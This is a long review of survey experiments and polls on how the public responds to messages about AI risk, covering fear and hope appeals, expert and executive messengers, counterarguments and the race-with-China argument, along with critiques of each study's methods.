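People may react differently to layoffs depending on whether the firm is struggling, enriching its shareholders or also creating new jobs. A survey of 24,493 people in eleven countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and South Korea, asked how strictly governments should regulate AI that displaces workers in three scenarios: firms' profits don't rise, profits do rise, or new jobs appear alongside the losses.

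According to Social Europe (2026), support for strict regulation was highest when job losses brought no extra profit, lower when they increased profits, and lowest when new jobs appeared. The effect of profits is more surprising than the effect of new jobs, because anger at companies that grow rich by firing workers should increase support for regulation. People may regard job losses without profit as pure waste, or hope that some of the profit will reach them through taxes, investment or lower prices.

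Left-leaning respondents wanted stricter rules than right-leaning ones, but the scenario mattered at least as much as ideology. In the scenario where new jobs appeared, the predicted preference for regulation fell below "moderate" in every ideological group except the left, which was close to moderate. So a campaigner who warns only that AI will destroy jobs may lose much of the audience's support for strict rules once an opponent promises new jobs.

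The scenarios told people what to assume, so the survey did not test whether a message can change what they expect. It is also unclear from Social Europe's account whether people were randomly assigned to scenarios. If everyone answered all three, the contrast between them may have encouraged people to vary their answers. The account's summary dates the fieldwork to spring 2024, but its main text gives 2024–2025. Either way, respondents answered before the AI incidents and political arguments of 2026.

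### Fearful, hopeful and mixed appeals

Johanna Roniger's master's dissertation at Oxford, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* (short for existential risk), compared warnings that differed in emotional tone but described the same central harm. Probably in the summer of 2023, she randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to one of three articles or a control group. All three articles explained that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe if people misused it or lost control of it. The fear article described only the dangers, the hope article stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

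The fear article raised perceived existential risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. The share of people who called the risk "extremely high", the top of a seven-point scale, was 2% in the control group and 9% after the fear article. If the groups were equal in size, at about 300 people each, that is roughly 6 people compared with 27, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The share who called the risk "extremely low" was a third of the control group's.

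Fear also had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. The question summarised different opinions about such a pause before people gave their own.

To measure support for regulation, Roniger asked about a federal agency that would oversee AI much as the Food and Drug Administration oversees medicines. Support was higher after each of the three articles than in the control group. Average support was highest after the hope article, but the differences between the articles were not statistically significant. With about 300 people per group, the study would often miss a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, so it can't settle whether hope increases support for regulation more than fear does.

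Roniger also used a mediation analysis to look for the reasons behind these effects. This method tests whether an article changed a feeling or belief, and whether people with more of that feeling or belief gave different answers about policy. People who felt more fear supported regulation more, even though average support was highest among those who read the hope article. She attributes at least part of that article's advantage to readers' beliefs that regulation would be effective and that the article was credible. Readers found the fear article less credible, which partly offset its effect on perceived risk.

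The second half of a mediation analysis is weaker than the first, because Roniger could randomly assign articles but not feelings. People who believe that regulation works may have supported it before reading the article. The articles differed in content as well as tone, because the hope article included information about solutions that the fear article left out. A reader of her post from the Existential Risk Observatory pointed out that, with only one article for each tone, some other property of the texts could explain the results. To isolate tone, a researcher would need several articles of each kind, all with the same facts.

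Roniger says she tested too many things without robust hypotheses and struggled to choose between statistical methods. She said in a later comment that it was hard to make solid recommendations from this study alone. The rise in perceived risk after the fear article fits Hoes and Gilardi's results. The explanation for hope's apparent advantage on regulation is much more speculative.

### Threat and efficacy

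Belief in a remedy is central to the best-known theory of frightening messages, the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in 1992. In this theory, people who receive a warning first judge the threat, meaning how severe the harm would be and how likely it is to reach them. If the threat seems trivial, they ignore the message. If it frightens them, they judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action would work and whether they can take it.

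When both threat and efficacy seem high, people try to control the danger, for instance by giving up smoking. When the threat seems high but nothing seems likely to help, they try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated. The theory therefore predicts that a frightening message that offers no remedy can fail or even backfire.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue from research on how people cope with thoughts of death that most people are likely to dismiss a blunt message that AI will kill everyone. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI.

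Roniger's fear article described a catastrophe and no remedy, so it is a useful test of whether readers defend themselves by denying the danger. Far fewer readers called the risk "extremely low", when denial should have made that answer more common. They also became more supportive of a pause and of regulation, and more willing to read and talk about AI risks. The only sign of the defensive reaction that the theory predicts is that readers found the article less credible, and this wasn't strong enough to reverse the effect.

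The results for the mixed article are also hard to reconcile with the theory. It combined danger with remedies, which should be the most effective approach, but it didn't significantly outperform the others on regulation. Roniger reports stronger intentions to seek information and start conversations after the fear and hope articles, but not after the mixed one.

These results don't refute the theory, partly because the survey offered a remedy and the fear article didn't. Someone who has just read about a catastrophe with no solution can agree to a federal agency in a second when a survey asks about one. Outside a survey, they would have to think of something to do, believe it could matter and spend an evening on it. Climate campaigners face a similar problem, because hardly anything one person does will noticeably change the climate. The kind of fear may also matter. In a British survey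 of 418 people, those who felt fearful about climate change were more supportive of climate policies, while those who felt dread were less supportive.

Efficacy could also explain why extinction warnings raise perceived risk but work poorly as calls to action. A resident can object to a data centre at a council meeting, but it is much less obvious how to object to superintelligence. The same reasoning fits the focus groups on jobs, where retraining seemed to be an achievable remedy, but an individual one. A political campaign depends on people believing that acting *together* would work, which psychologists call collective efficacy. *Fear and collective efficacy under abstract risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues from past cases of regulation that people can keep this belief without understanding a technology, as long as its harms are visible and the tools for governing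 it are credible.

A direct test would need four articles presenting the same facts in a frightening or calm tone, with or without a specific remedy. The theory predicts that the remedy will help the frightening version more. If the remedy added ten percentage points to petition signatures after the frightening article and two after the calm one, that would support the theory. If it added five points after each, remedies would still be worth including, but the result would not support the theory.

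## Whether it matters that scientists or company leaders give the warning

Readers found Roniger's fear article less credible than they might have, and a warning's credibility may also depend on who gives it. Campaigners often quote Nobel laureates or the heads of AI companies because they expect the name to help persuade people. To test whether it does, researchers have to separate the source cue from the argument. An argument gives a reason that listeners can judge without knowing who said it, such as "We could lose control of AI because it may learn to hide its goals." "Geoffrey Hinton thinks AI could endanger civilisation" is a source cue, because the only reason it offers is that Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, believes it.

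### How an expert's estimate can reassure people

A source cue can work through people's trust in the speaker and through the content of the speaker's estimate. Trust determines how far listeners move towards the speaker's view, while the estimate determines whether they move up or down. In a simple model,

new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × speaker's estimate,

where w is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the listener gives to the speaker.

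Suppose two people hear that experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 5%, and each gives that figure a weight of 20%. One, whose estimate was 24%, lowers it to 0.8 × 24 + 0.2 × 5 = 20.2%. The other, whose estimate was 1%, raises it to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8%. The same figure makes the first person less worried and the second more worried, even though they trust experts equally. If both trusted experts more and gave the figure a weight of 50%, their estimates would move further, to 14.5% and 3%.

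Which expert people hear about therefore matters a great deal. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. A column in The Blaze, a conservative outlet, cites estimates of 20% from Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, and 25% from Dario Amodei, who runs its rival Anthropic. The table applies the same 20% weight to each.

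| Estimate the listener hears | Listener who starts at 24% | Listener who starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun, about 0% | 19.2% | 0.8% |
| Typical AI researcher, 5% | 20.2% | 1.8% |
| Musk, 20% | 23.2% | 4.8% |
| Amodei, 25% | 24.2% | 5.8% |
| Yampolskiy, 99% | 39.0% | 20.6% |

These estimates refer to slightly different outcomes, and few listeners would give an estimate of 99% as much weight as one of 5%. But the table shows why "experts are worried" could alarm people more than the experts' actual number, because the vague message gives those who are already worried no lower figure to move towards.

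A group's average can hide this. If seven people in a group of ten start at 1% and three start at 40%, and the 5% figure moves them to 1.8% and 33%, the average falls from 12.7% to 11.2% even though most of the group has become more worried. A similar effect may partly explain why an argument from expert opinion did poorly in a poll by the research group AI Impacts.

The 5% figure comes from AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* says that half of respondents gave a probability of 5% or more. It would be just as accurate, and sound much calmer, to say that half gave 5% or less. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He declined because he thought many of the questions assumed the perspective of people who fear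 extinction. If other sceptics also declined, the typical researcher's estimate may be lower than 5%. A listener who knows about this objection may give the figure less weight.

### Whether people trust AI scientists and AI companies

Americans rate AI scientists less favourably than other scientists. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) used surveys of randomly recruited US adults, including 1,716 in February 2025. Respondents scored each item from 1 to 5, with higher scores always more favourable.

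| Item | AI scientists (February 2025) | Scientists in general (February 2025) | Climate scientists (November 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |

AI scientists scored lowest on the item about unintended consequences, which belongs to a group that the researchers call prudence. This means that many people think AI scientists' work has effects they didn't intend. Respondents seem to see them as capable but careless. That view would presumably make a scientist's assurance that AI is safe less convincing, but it might not weaken a warning, because someone who already suspects AI scientists of creating problems they didn't foresee has little reason to doubt one who admits it.

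AI scientists have an advantage as messengers because liberals and conservatives rate them more similarly than they rate other scientists. Averaged across all 13 items, liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did, and scientists in general 0.85 points higher. The gap for AI scientists was 0.28 points in February 2025, down from 0.48 a year earlier. A warning from an AI scientist should be less likely to divide people by politics than one from a climate scientist, unless the political arguments of 2026 have changed this. However, these are ratings of a profession, and Walter and colleagues did not test whether a higher rating makes a warning more persuasive.

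Companies also have a trust problem. Gallup (2026) found that Americans had become less likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly. In an August 2023 poll listed by the campaign group Public Citizen, 82% of voters didn't trust technology executives to regulate themselves. But people who wouldn't let executives write the rules can still believe their warnings, and may see those warnings as a further reason for outside control.

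Trust can also affect what people conclude from a warning. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) reports a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans in which people who trusted AI companies more tended to support regulation less. If a candid warning makes an executive seem responsible, listeners might worry more about AI but be more willing to let the company manage it. The survey can't show whether this happens, because it measured existing attitudes and didn't give anyone a warning.

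### Changing the messenger but keeping the message

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomised the message and its source separately. They recruited 2,142 Americans through Prolific in 2025 and assigned them to a control group or to read one of four short texts. Two texts said AI could cut energy use and carbon emissions in buildings. The other two said AI's demand for electricity could rival that of entire countries. The texts in each pair were almost identical, except that one credited its claims to scientific research and the other to a news article.

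Belief that AI would benefit the environment, measured on a scale from −100 to 100, differed by about 50 points between people who read the positive text and those who read the negative one, but by about 2 points at most depending on the source cited. The positive text raised that belief by 20.4 points when it cited scientists and 20.7 when it cited the news. The negative text lowered it by 28.4 points when it cited scientists and 30.4 when it cited the news.

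The messenger made a statistically significant difference to only one outcome, people's preference for a fridge with AI over a traditional one. Positive messages from scientists increased that preference by 9 points more than positive messages from the news did (p = 0.036). Brodeur and colleagues measured more than ten outcomes for both positive and negative messages, so chance alone would probably produce about one result like this. They write in their discussion that the messenger generally did matter, but that sentence contradicts their results and looks like a slip.

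The policy results are more consistent with a modest source effect. The negative text raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 7.6 points when it cited a scientist. The effect was 5.4 points across the scientist and news versions combined, which implies roughly 3 points for the news version alone. The gap between the two versions could easily be due to chance, though it could also be real and too small for this study to detect.

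The two sources also differed only slightly, because a news article that reports research is already partly a scientific source and both versions contained the same figures. Neither version named a person whom readers might admire or dislike, and neither source had an obvious interest in frightening people. The study is good evidence that adding the word "scientist" to a text full of statistics does little. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of famous scientists, or of company heads who warn against their own products.

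Brodeur and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Hafner and co-authors on households' choice of heating. It varied the messenger more widely, comparing four kinds who differed in knowledge and trustworthiness. Again, the framing of the message affected the results but the messenger did not. But most people have no strong feelings about who advises them on heating, so the result may not apply to someone like Musk.

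Opinion polls offer another small test. On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 US adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in some AI development, and 69% said they supported such a pause. Later that month, YouGov split respondents into groups. Support was 58% among those who heard nothing about the letter and 61% among those who heard the original introduction, which also mentioned the signatories' fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". The leaders' endorsement and their stated reason together therefore added only about three points. Many respondents may already have heard of the letter, which would make the difference smaller.

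Rethink Priorities found lower support, 51%, in its own poll that month, where respondents read that "some" technology leaders wanted a pause and others did not. Elsey and Moss (2023) suggest in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* that this more neutral wording may explain the gap. The polls also differed in other ways, including a neutral answer that 20% of Rethink Priorities' respondents chose, so the gap can't show how much the number of signatories matters.

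### Executives in the dial tests

Engagious' focus groups heard from messengers with much stronger reputations. The July 2026 script began with current problems, such as lost jobs and harm to children, then turned to catastrophe and then to government action. Warnings from the company heads Musk, Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI failed to convince conservatives, but liberals found them fairly convincing.

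In August, the Hugging Face incident replaced these warnings in the script. Engagious says the new story had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that many participants were horrified. Participants mentioned films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, perhaps because the revised script explicitly compared AI risk to science fiction.

Engagious removed the executives' warnings and added the incident at the same time, so the results can't show that conservatives are persuaded by evidence but not by executives. The incident might have worked just as well alongside the warnings. No group heard the same warning from a scientist, so the first round can't show whether conservatives distrusted executives in particular or doubted any prediction of catastrophe. The script also presented all three men together, so a listener who admired Musk and disliked Altman had one reason to trust the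 warning and another to doubt it.

The format also adds uncertainty, because people in a focus group hear one another and one horrified participant can affect how the others react. Engagious does not publish the number of participants or the dial scores behind its summary. The comparison between the two rounds is only suggestive, since participants were not randomly assigned and the script changed in other ways too.

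Failing to persuade conservatives about catastrophe seems to have cost the campaign little support for its policies. In the first round, participants supported all six proposed measures whether or not they feared a catastrophe:

- government tests of AI systems for risks
- compulsory reports of worrying incidents
- a "kill switch" for emergencies
- stronger export controls on AI chips
- freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing
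- more say for citizens over data centres.

In both rounds, conservatives were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation", because they mistrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals in August doubted that the government would enforce rules competently. Some conservative men feared that American rules would leave China unconstrained, and most of these men favoured a binding international agreement.

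### Studies that come close to testing named speakers

No published experiment appears to have given randomly chosen people the same warning about AI risk from Hinton, from a company head and from a departing employee. Several studies have used real speakers, but each speaker said something different.

In the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys of April 2023, about 50 people saw each media item, and average support for a six-month pause by AI laboratories rose from 24% beforehand to 39% afterwards. Support was highest, at 54%, after television interviews with two professors, Stuart Russell on CNN and Gary Marcus on CNBC. A Fox News article quoting an AI "godfather" raised people's stated likelihood of voting in a referendum on a pause by only 0.1 points on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 1.5 for the Russell interview. This gap may not be due to who was speaking, because the man quoted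 in the article said only that AI wiping out humanity was "not inconceivable", a weaker claim than a call for a pause, and people read his words instead of watching him.

*Why do Experts Disagree* surveyed AI experts and randomly assigned them to read texts by authors including Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Each author made a different argument, so here too, differences in response could come from the author's name or the argument.

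In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed almost 6,200 Americans quotations from public figures without naming the speakers. Among voters, 60% agreed with Pope Leo XIV that the builders of AI must "cultivate moral discernment", 38% agreed with Altman that AI would greatly speed up scientific progress, and 32% agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation. These figures rank the statements, but they don't measure whether Altman's name helps or harms his message. The researchers could have measured that by showing the names to half the respondents.

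Such an experiment could easily become deceptive, since researchers can't honestly attribute a warning of extinction to LeCun. Using the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement from May 2023 would avoid this problem, because Hinton, Bengio, Altman and Amodei all signed it. Researchers could truthfully tell one group that Hinton and Bengio had signed the sentence, tell another that Altman and Amodei had, and show a third group the sentence without names. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD, they would need about 1,600 people in each group, four times as many as for a difference of 0.2 SD. They should also ask for people's estimates beforehand, since the same cue can raise some estimates and lower others.

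Some people interested in AI risk have wondered whether warnings that come mostly from male technologists put off listeners unlike them. The polls give this idea little support. Elsey and Moss found that women supported a pause more than men did, and that men were about one and a half times as likely to oppose it. Women might have supported it even more if they had heard about AI from other women, but only an experiment could show that.

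### Marketing or confession

People can interpret an executive's warning as marketing or as a confession that the product is dangerous. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) notes that talk of AI's power and dangers also suggests that only a handful of firms can make it safely, a message that helps them raise money. In the second interpretation, an executive would be unlikely to tell customers that a product could ruin their lives without believing it, because doing so may drive them away and invite regulation.

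How much an executive's warning should worry a listener depends mainly on how likely the executive would be to give the same warning if AI were harmless. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that AI is seriously dangerous and that, if it is, 80% of executives would say so. If 60% would also say so about harmless AI to attract investors, a warning should raise the listener's estimate only to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.42), or about 36%. If just 10% would do so, because frightening customers is bad for business, the estimate should rise to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07), or about 77%. A warning should make the listener less worried only if executives would be more likely to warn about harmless AI than about dangerous AI. Both calculations assume that executives know whether AI is dangerous, but a sincere executive can be wrong.

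Axios reports that the message works with investors but scares consumers, so how much a warning hurts the speaker's company depends on who hears it. A general remark about extinction at an investor conference does the company little harm. A warning should persuade more if the speaker also supports rules that would delay their own product, because the company then has more to lose.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary people reason in both ways. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) reports a survey in which 1,087 US adults recorded spoken answers to open questions in March and April 2026. Respondents heard Musk's claim that the danger of AI is "much greater than the danger of nuclear warheads", then said whether they trusted him to manage the risks. The warning affected many of them, but a majority didn't trust him. Several said, without prompting, that it was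 contradictory to warn about AI while building it. A sizeable minority thought his intelligence and record made him better placed than most to manage the risks.

The survey had no control group, and trusting Musk to manage a risk is different from believing him about it. But the answers show that people can accept Musk's warning even if they reject Musk himself. One respondent to Toscano and Stone's survey treated the industry's own words as proof, writing that AI was a mistake "and the creators of it have said so themselves". The Blaze's column also attributes public unease partly to insiders' warnings, so at least one conservative writer takes those warnings more seriously than Engagious' conservative participants did.

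People outside the companies also face some suspicion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's negative view of the technology. It also reports that two of the AI safety movement's most influential donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. A listener who learns of these investments may discount a charity's warning as well as a company's.

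Departing employees may be the most useful speakers for testing the confession argument, because they can visibly lose money by giving a warning. An employee is unlikely to resign and give up valuable shares for publicity, although some may have a grievance or a job at a rival company. Researchers could attribute the same warning to someone who gave up shares and to someone who kept them. If people judge warnings by what they cost the speaker, the person who gave up shares should be more persuasive. Researchers could also tell some readers that an executive was raising money when he gave his warning. That should weaken the warning for readers who had taken it as a confession, but change little for those who already thought it was marketing.

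## What happens when arguments for concern meet opposing arguments

People who hear a warning about AI will probably also hear someone dispute it, such as a columnist who calls the danger science fiction or a senator who says strict rules would let China win. Most experiments leave out the opposing argument. The May 2024 study that tested one article on AI's benefits and another on its risks, for instance, had no group that read both. Researchers call it competitive exposure when the same person sees opposing messages, and few have tried it with AI.

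### Ten arguments and a text about music

For *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, the research group AI Impacts polled about 570 Americans in 2024, in four rounds, with 500 people in the main one. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again.

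Ten of the arguments came from AI Impacts' list, *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. One is that people will build highly competent AI systems that pursue goals on their own, but will fail to give them goals compatible with human welfare, so the systems will end up controlling the future. AI Impacts introduced the eleventh text, a control, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it was only an argument that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

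In the main round, which presented the arguments without replies, 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. Estimates averaged 24% beforehand, and the average rise for the ten real arguments was about 1.3 percentage points. If those shares apply to all 500 people, about 100 raised their estimate and 75 lowered it. Random changes of mind would produce a gap at least that large about one time in fifteen, so this is weak evidence that the arguments raised estimates at all.

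The arguments that did best were about familiar human processes getting out of hand:

- people with much greater power choosing futures that others would consider catastrophic
- AI giving people catastrophically destructive tools
- events moving too fast for humans to keep control.

Arguments about AI systems as a rival species or as agents with bad goals came next. The argument from expert opinion came last, probably because its example of an expert estimate, 5%, was below participants' median starting estimate of 11%.

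This ranking is very uncertain because each argument had only about 45 readers, of whom perhaps nine moved up and seven moved down. For a group that small, the gap between the shares moving up and down has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, so a second poll could easily rank the arguments differently.

The text about music was third worst at raising estimates but was rated third most compelling, perhaps because participants simply agreed that AI will change music. A high rating can therefore mean that people accept an argument without thinking it shows any danger. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. A campaign that picks the warnings people rate as most convincing could end up with the ones that are easiest to agree with. The differences in ratings were small, though, since all eleven texts averaged between 2 and 3.

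### The same arguments with replies

In the first round, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument, and most people who changed their estimate lowered it. With counterarguments included, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same. If people were equally likely to move either way, a split this uneven would occur in about one in 80 polls. AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in the second and fourth rounds, and estimates then rose overall.

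| | Counterarguments included (40 people) | Main round, no counterarguments (500 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Raised their estimate | 18% | 20% |
| Lowered it | 53% | 15% |
| Kept it the same | 30% | 65% |

The share who became more worried was almost the same in both columns. The counterarguments seem to have persuaded people to lower an estimate they would otherwise have kept.

But participants weren't randomly assigned to see the counterarguments. Different people took part in each round, on different days, and AI Impacts was still changing the survey. It found, for example, that the answer format affected how often people changed their number, which might explain why so few people in the first column kept theirs. A format that makes people change their number more often shouldn't make three times as many lower it as raise it, so the counterarguments probably had an effect. AI Impacts could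 have measured that effect much better by showing the counterarguments to a random half of the participants in a single round.

The counterarguments may not have been good. A reader who commented on *Ten arguments* called them "consistently bad". For example, the reply to the argument about destructive tools was that technologies dangerous enough to cause extinction may not be feasible soon, even with relatively advanced AI. The reader found this very easy to dismiss, since AI can already predict protein structures and could help with biological weapons. If poor replies moved that many people, participants may have reacted less to what the replies said than to learning that the argument was disputed.

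Another commenter suggested answering each counterargument in turn. The Harvard event in March 2026 came close to this, because Soares could respond to Kestin's counterarguments. The audience's average estimate of the risk still rose, and Kestin and Soares found that agreement with the extinction statement went from 93% to 96%. So a talk about AI risk can raise concern despite half an hour of objections when the speaker can reply. Without a control group, though, we can't tell whether the objections reduced the talk's effect.

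### How opposing messages can combine

The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman developed a theory of competitive framing in the 2000s to explain what happens when people hear both sides. Opposing frames may cancel each other out. The stronger frame, meaning the one people find more relevant and convincing, may win. Or a weak frame may help the other side, because people who hear a weak reply to a warning may decide that the warning is right.

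Suppose a warning alone raises support for regulation by 6 percentage points and a rebuttal alone lowers it by 4. If each message has the same effect whether or not people see the other, support among those who see both should be 2 points higher than in the control group. Any other difference is an interaction, meaning that one message has changed how people respond to the other.

| What happens when people see both | Change in support | Interaction |
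|---|---|---|
| Each message keeps its own effect | +2 | 0 |
| The stronger message wins outright | +6 | +4 |
| The weak rebuttal helps the warning | +8 | +6 |
| The rebuttal discredits the warning | −3 | −5 |

The table shows why testing each message alone isn't enough. The warning could raise concern by 6 and the rebuttal lower it by 4 when tested separately, whether the warning's effect grows or collapses when people also see the rebuttal. To distinguish these cases, researchers need four groups, which see nothing, only the warning, only the rebuttal, or both.

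They also need many participants. If about 60% of the public supports regulation, an experiment needs roughly 1,500 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect from one message. Detecting a 5-point interaction with the same probability takes about 3,000 per group, or 12,000 in all, because the estimate combines the uncertainty in four group averages instead of two.

Researchers often decide which frames are strong by having a separate group rate them in advance. That method may be unreliable for AI, because the music text would have passed as one of the strongest warnings.

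### Three speeches about automation

The closest experiment to a full test was about jobs, not catastrophe. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, a discussion paper that has not been peer reviewed, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024. They randomly assigned people to a control group or to one of three speeches by an imaginary politician. In the optimistic speech, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote automation and AI. In the pessimistic speech, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced speech, the politician called the future uncertain and combined both sets of predictions and promises.

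Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and gave reasons. They could also sign one of three petitions calling for policies like those in the speeches. The table shows differences from the control group in percentage points. One column adds the effects of the two one-sided speeches, which gives the effect expected from the balanced speech if there is no interaction between them.

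| Answer | Optimistic speech | Pessimistic speech | The two added together | Balanced speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians should intervene | −2.6 | +6.7 | +4.1 | +4.0 |
| Mentions job losses as a reason | −2.9 | +12.1 | +9.2 | +5.5 |
| Willing to sign one of the petitions | −3.0 | no significant effect | | −3.5 |

On intervention, the effect of the balanced speech was almost exactly the sum of the other two speeches' effects. The net effect favored the concerned side because its message was stronger on its own. The close match is partly luck, because with groups of this size the margin of error on the interaction is about 3.5 points either way. The result rules out the most extreme cases in the earlier table, but not a modest interaction.

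The balanced speech prompted fewer mentions of job losses than adding the separate effects of the good and bad news would predict. The shortfall of 3.7 points is about twice its standard error, so it could be a real interaction in which the good news weakened the effect of the bad. It could also be because each speech had three paragraphs, which left the balanced one less room to discuss lost jobs.

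The question about intervention is also ambiguous, because subsidising AI is a form of intervention. The balanced speech promised to promote AI as well as to protect workers, and its readers were 3.6 points more likely than the control group to support tax credits for innovation. Some of the 4-point rise may therefore have come from people who wanted the government to promote AI.

The paper bases its subtitle's claim that "politicizing AI reduces mobilization potential" on the drop in willingness to sign. But the pessimistic speech caused no significant drop. The balanced speech caused one, almost entirely because fewer people chose the optimistic petition. Only the optimistic speech clearly reduced support for the pessimistic petition, by 2.3 points. These results suggest that a campaign to protect workers would lose little support if voters heard both sides, but could lose some if they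 heard only the optimistic side.

However, a blended speech is a mild form of competition, because one politician presents both possibilities as reasonable. In a real argument, opponents say that the other side is wrong or has a hidden motive, which could produce the interactions that did not appear here. Battiston and colleagues also made people answer questions about the speech correctly before they could continue, whereas voters outside a survey can ignore a side that doesn't interest them.

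### Why people reject the extinction statement

An experiment on warnings of catastrophe would need rebuttals that sceptics believe. Rethink Priorities collected some after its June 2023 poll on the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement by asking 1,101 new American respondents whether they agreed with the statement and why. It then grouped the explanations by theme for the 342 who disagreed, allowing more than one theme per answer.

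| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | 11% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% | 7% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% | 7% |
| People will keep AI under control | 9% | 3% |
| AI has benefits | 9% | 3% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% | 2% |
| The fear is science fiction | 3% | 1% |

The most common objection is that something else deserves attention first, rather than that extinction is impossible. The statement invites this objection by naming two other risks, pandemics and nuclear war. Many respondents also brought up climate change, which the statement doesn't mention. Younger people were more likely than older people to mention other priorities (43% compared with 28%).

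Someone with this objection may still support rules for AI. A person can believe that nuclear war matters more than AI and also want the government to test new AI systems. The objection is therefore a much stronger argument against making AI a priority than against a licensing law. If researchers paired it with a warning and asked only how likely extinction is, it would seem to have no effect, because it doesn't dispute that likelihood. The counterarguments in the AI Impacts poll did dispute the likelihood of extinction, which was also what the poll measured.

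Only about ten people mentioned science fiction, although films came up readily in Engagious's focus groups.

People's stated reasons can also mislead. Rethink Priorities warns that respondents may have disagreed for reasons they weren't aware of and found an explanation afterwards. Open answers also seem to undercount plain disbelief, since 13% of respondents in its June poll put the chance of extinction at exactly zero. The survey also predates the AI incidents of 2026, which must have made it harder to say that AI is not a threat yet or will always do as it is told.

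Published sceptics argue somewhat differently. Swoboda and colleagues analyse three arguments common in public debate. One, the distraction argument, is similar to "other priorities", and another, "checkpoints for intervention", resembles ordinary people's confidence that humans will stay in control. No published experiment on extinction warnings appears to have used any of the three as the rebuttal.

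### The race with China

The other main opponent of safety rules doesn't need to deny that AI is dangerous. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a legal article, describes the claim that countries must give up safety oversight to win a race for AI. He breaks it into three assumptions:

1. Faster development gives a country a lasting lead.
2. Safety rules slow development down.
3. A country that leads without such rules is safer overall.

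Politicians and companies have often used versions of this argument. Abiri quotes Vice President JD Vance, who warned in Paris in February 2025 that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement in which Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

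Abiri rejects all three assumptions. He counters the first by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. That could be a good rebuttal, but it could also backfire, because a listener who learns that China has nearly caught up may want the United States to go faster.

The clearest experiment on these arguments dates from 2018, four years before ChatGPT, when Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans for *Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Everyone read that leading analysts said an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Three randomly chosen groups also each read a different short news article. In one, a senior official at the National Security Council said the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. In another, Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of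 a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning and quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then judged two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if that might make the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some advantages. The Center for the Governance of AI's chapter on this experiment, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, reports that only the Musk article clearly changed any answers. Reading it reduced agreement with more military investment "by 27%", though the chapter doesn't specify what that is a percentage of.

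These results don't establish that the race argument is weak and the warning strong. The control group had already read that a race with China was under way, so the official's article had little to add. Hawking's article also warned of war but did not have the same effect as Musk's. The difference may be due to Musk himself, the wording or chance. Nobody read both the official's article and a warning, so the experiment can't show which would have more influence on someone who read both.

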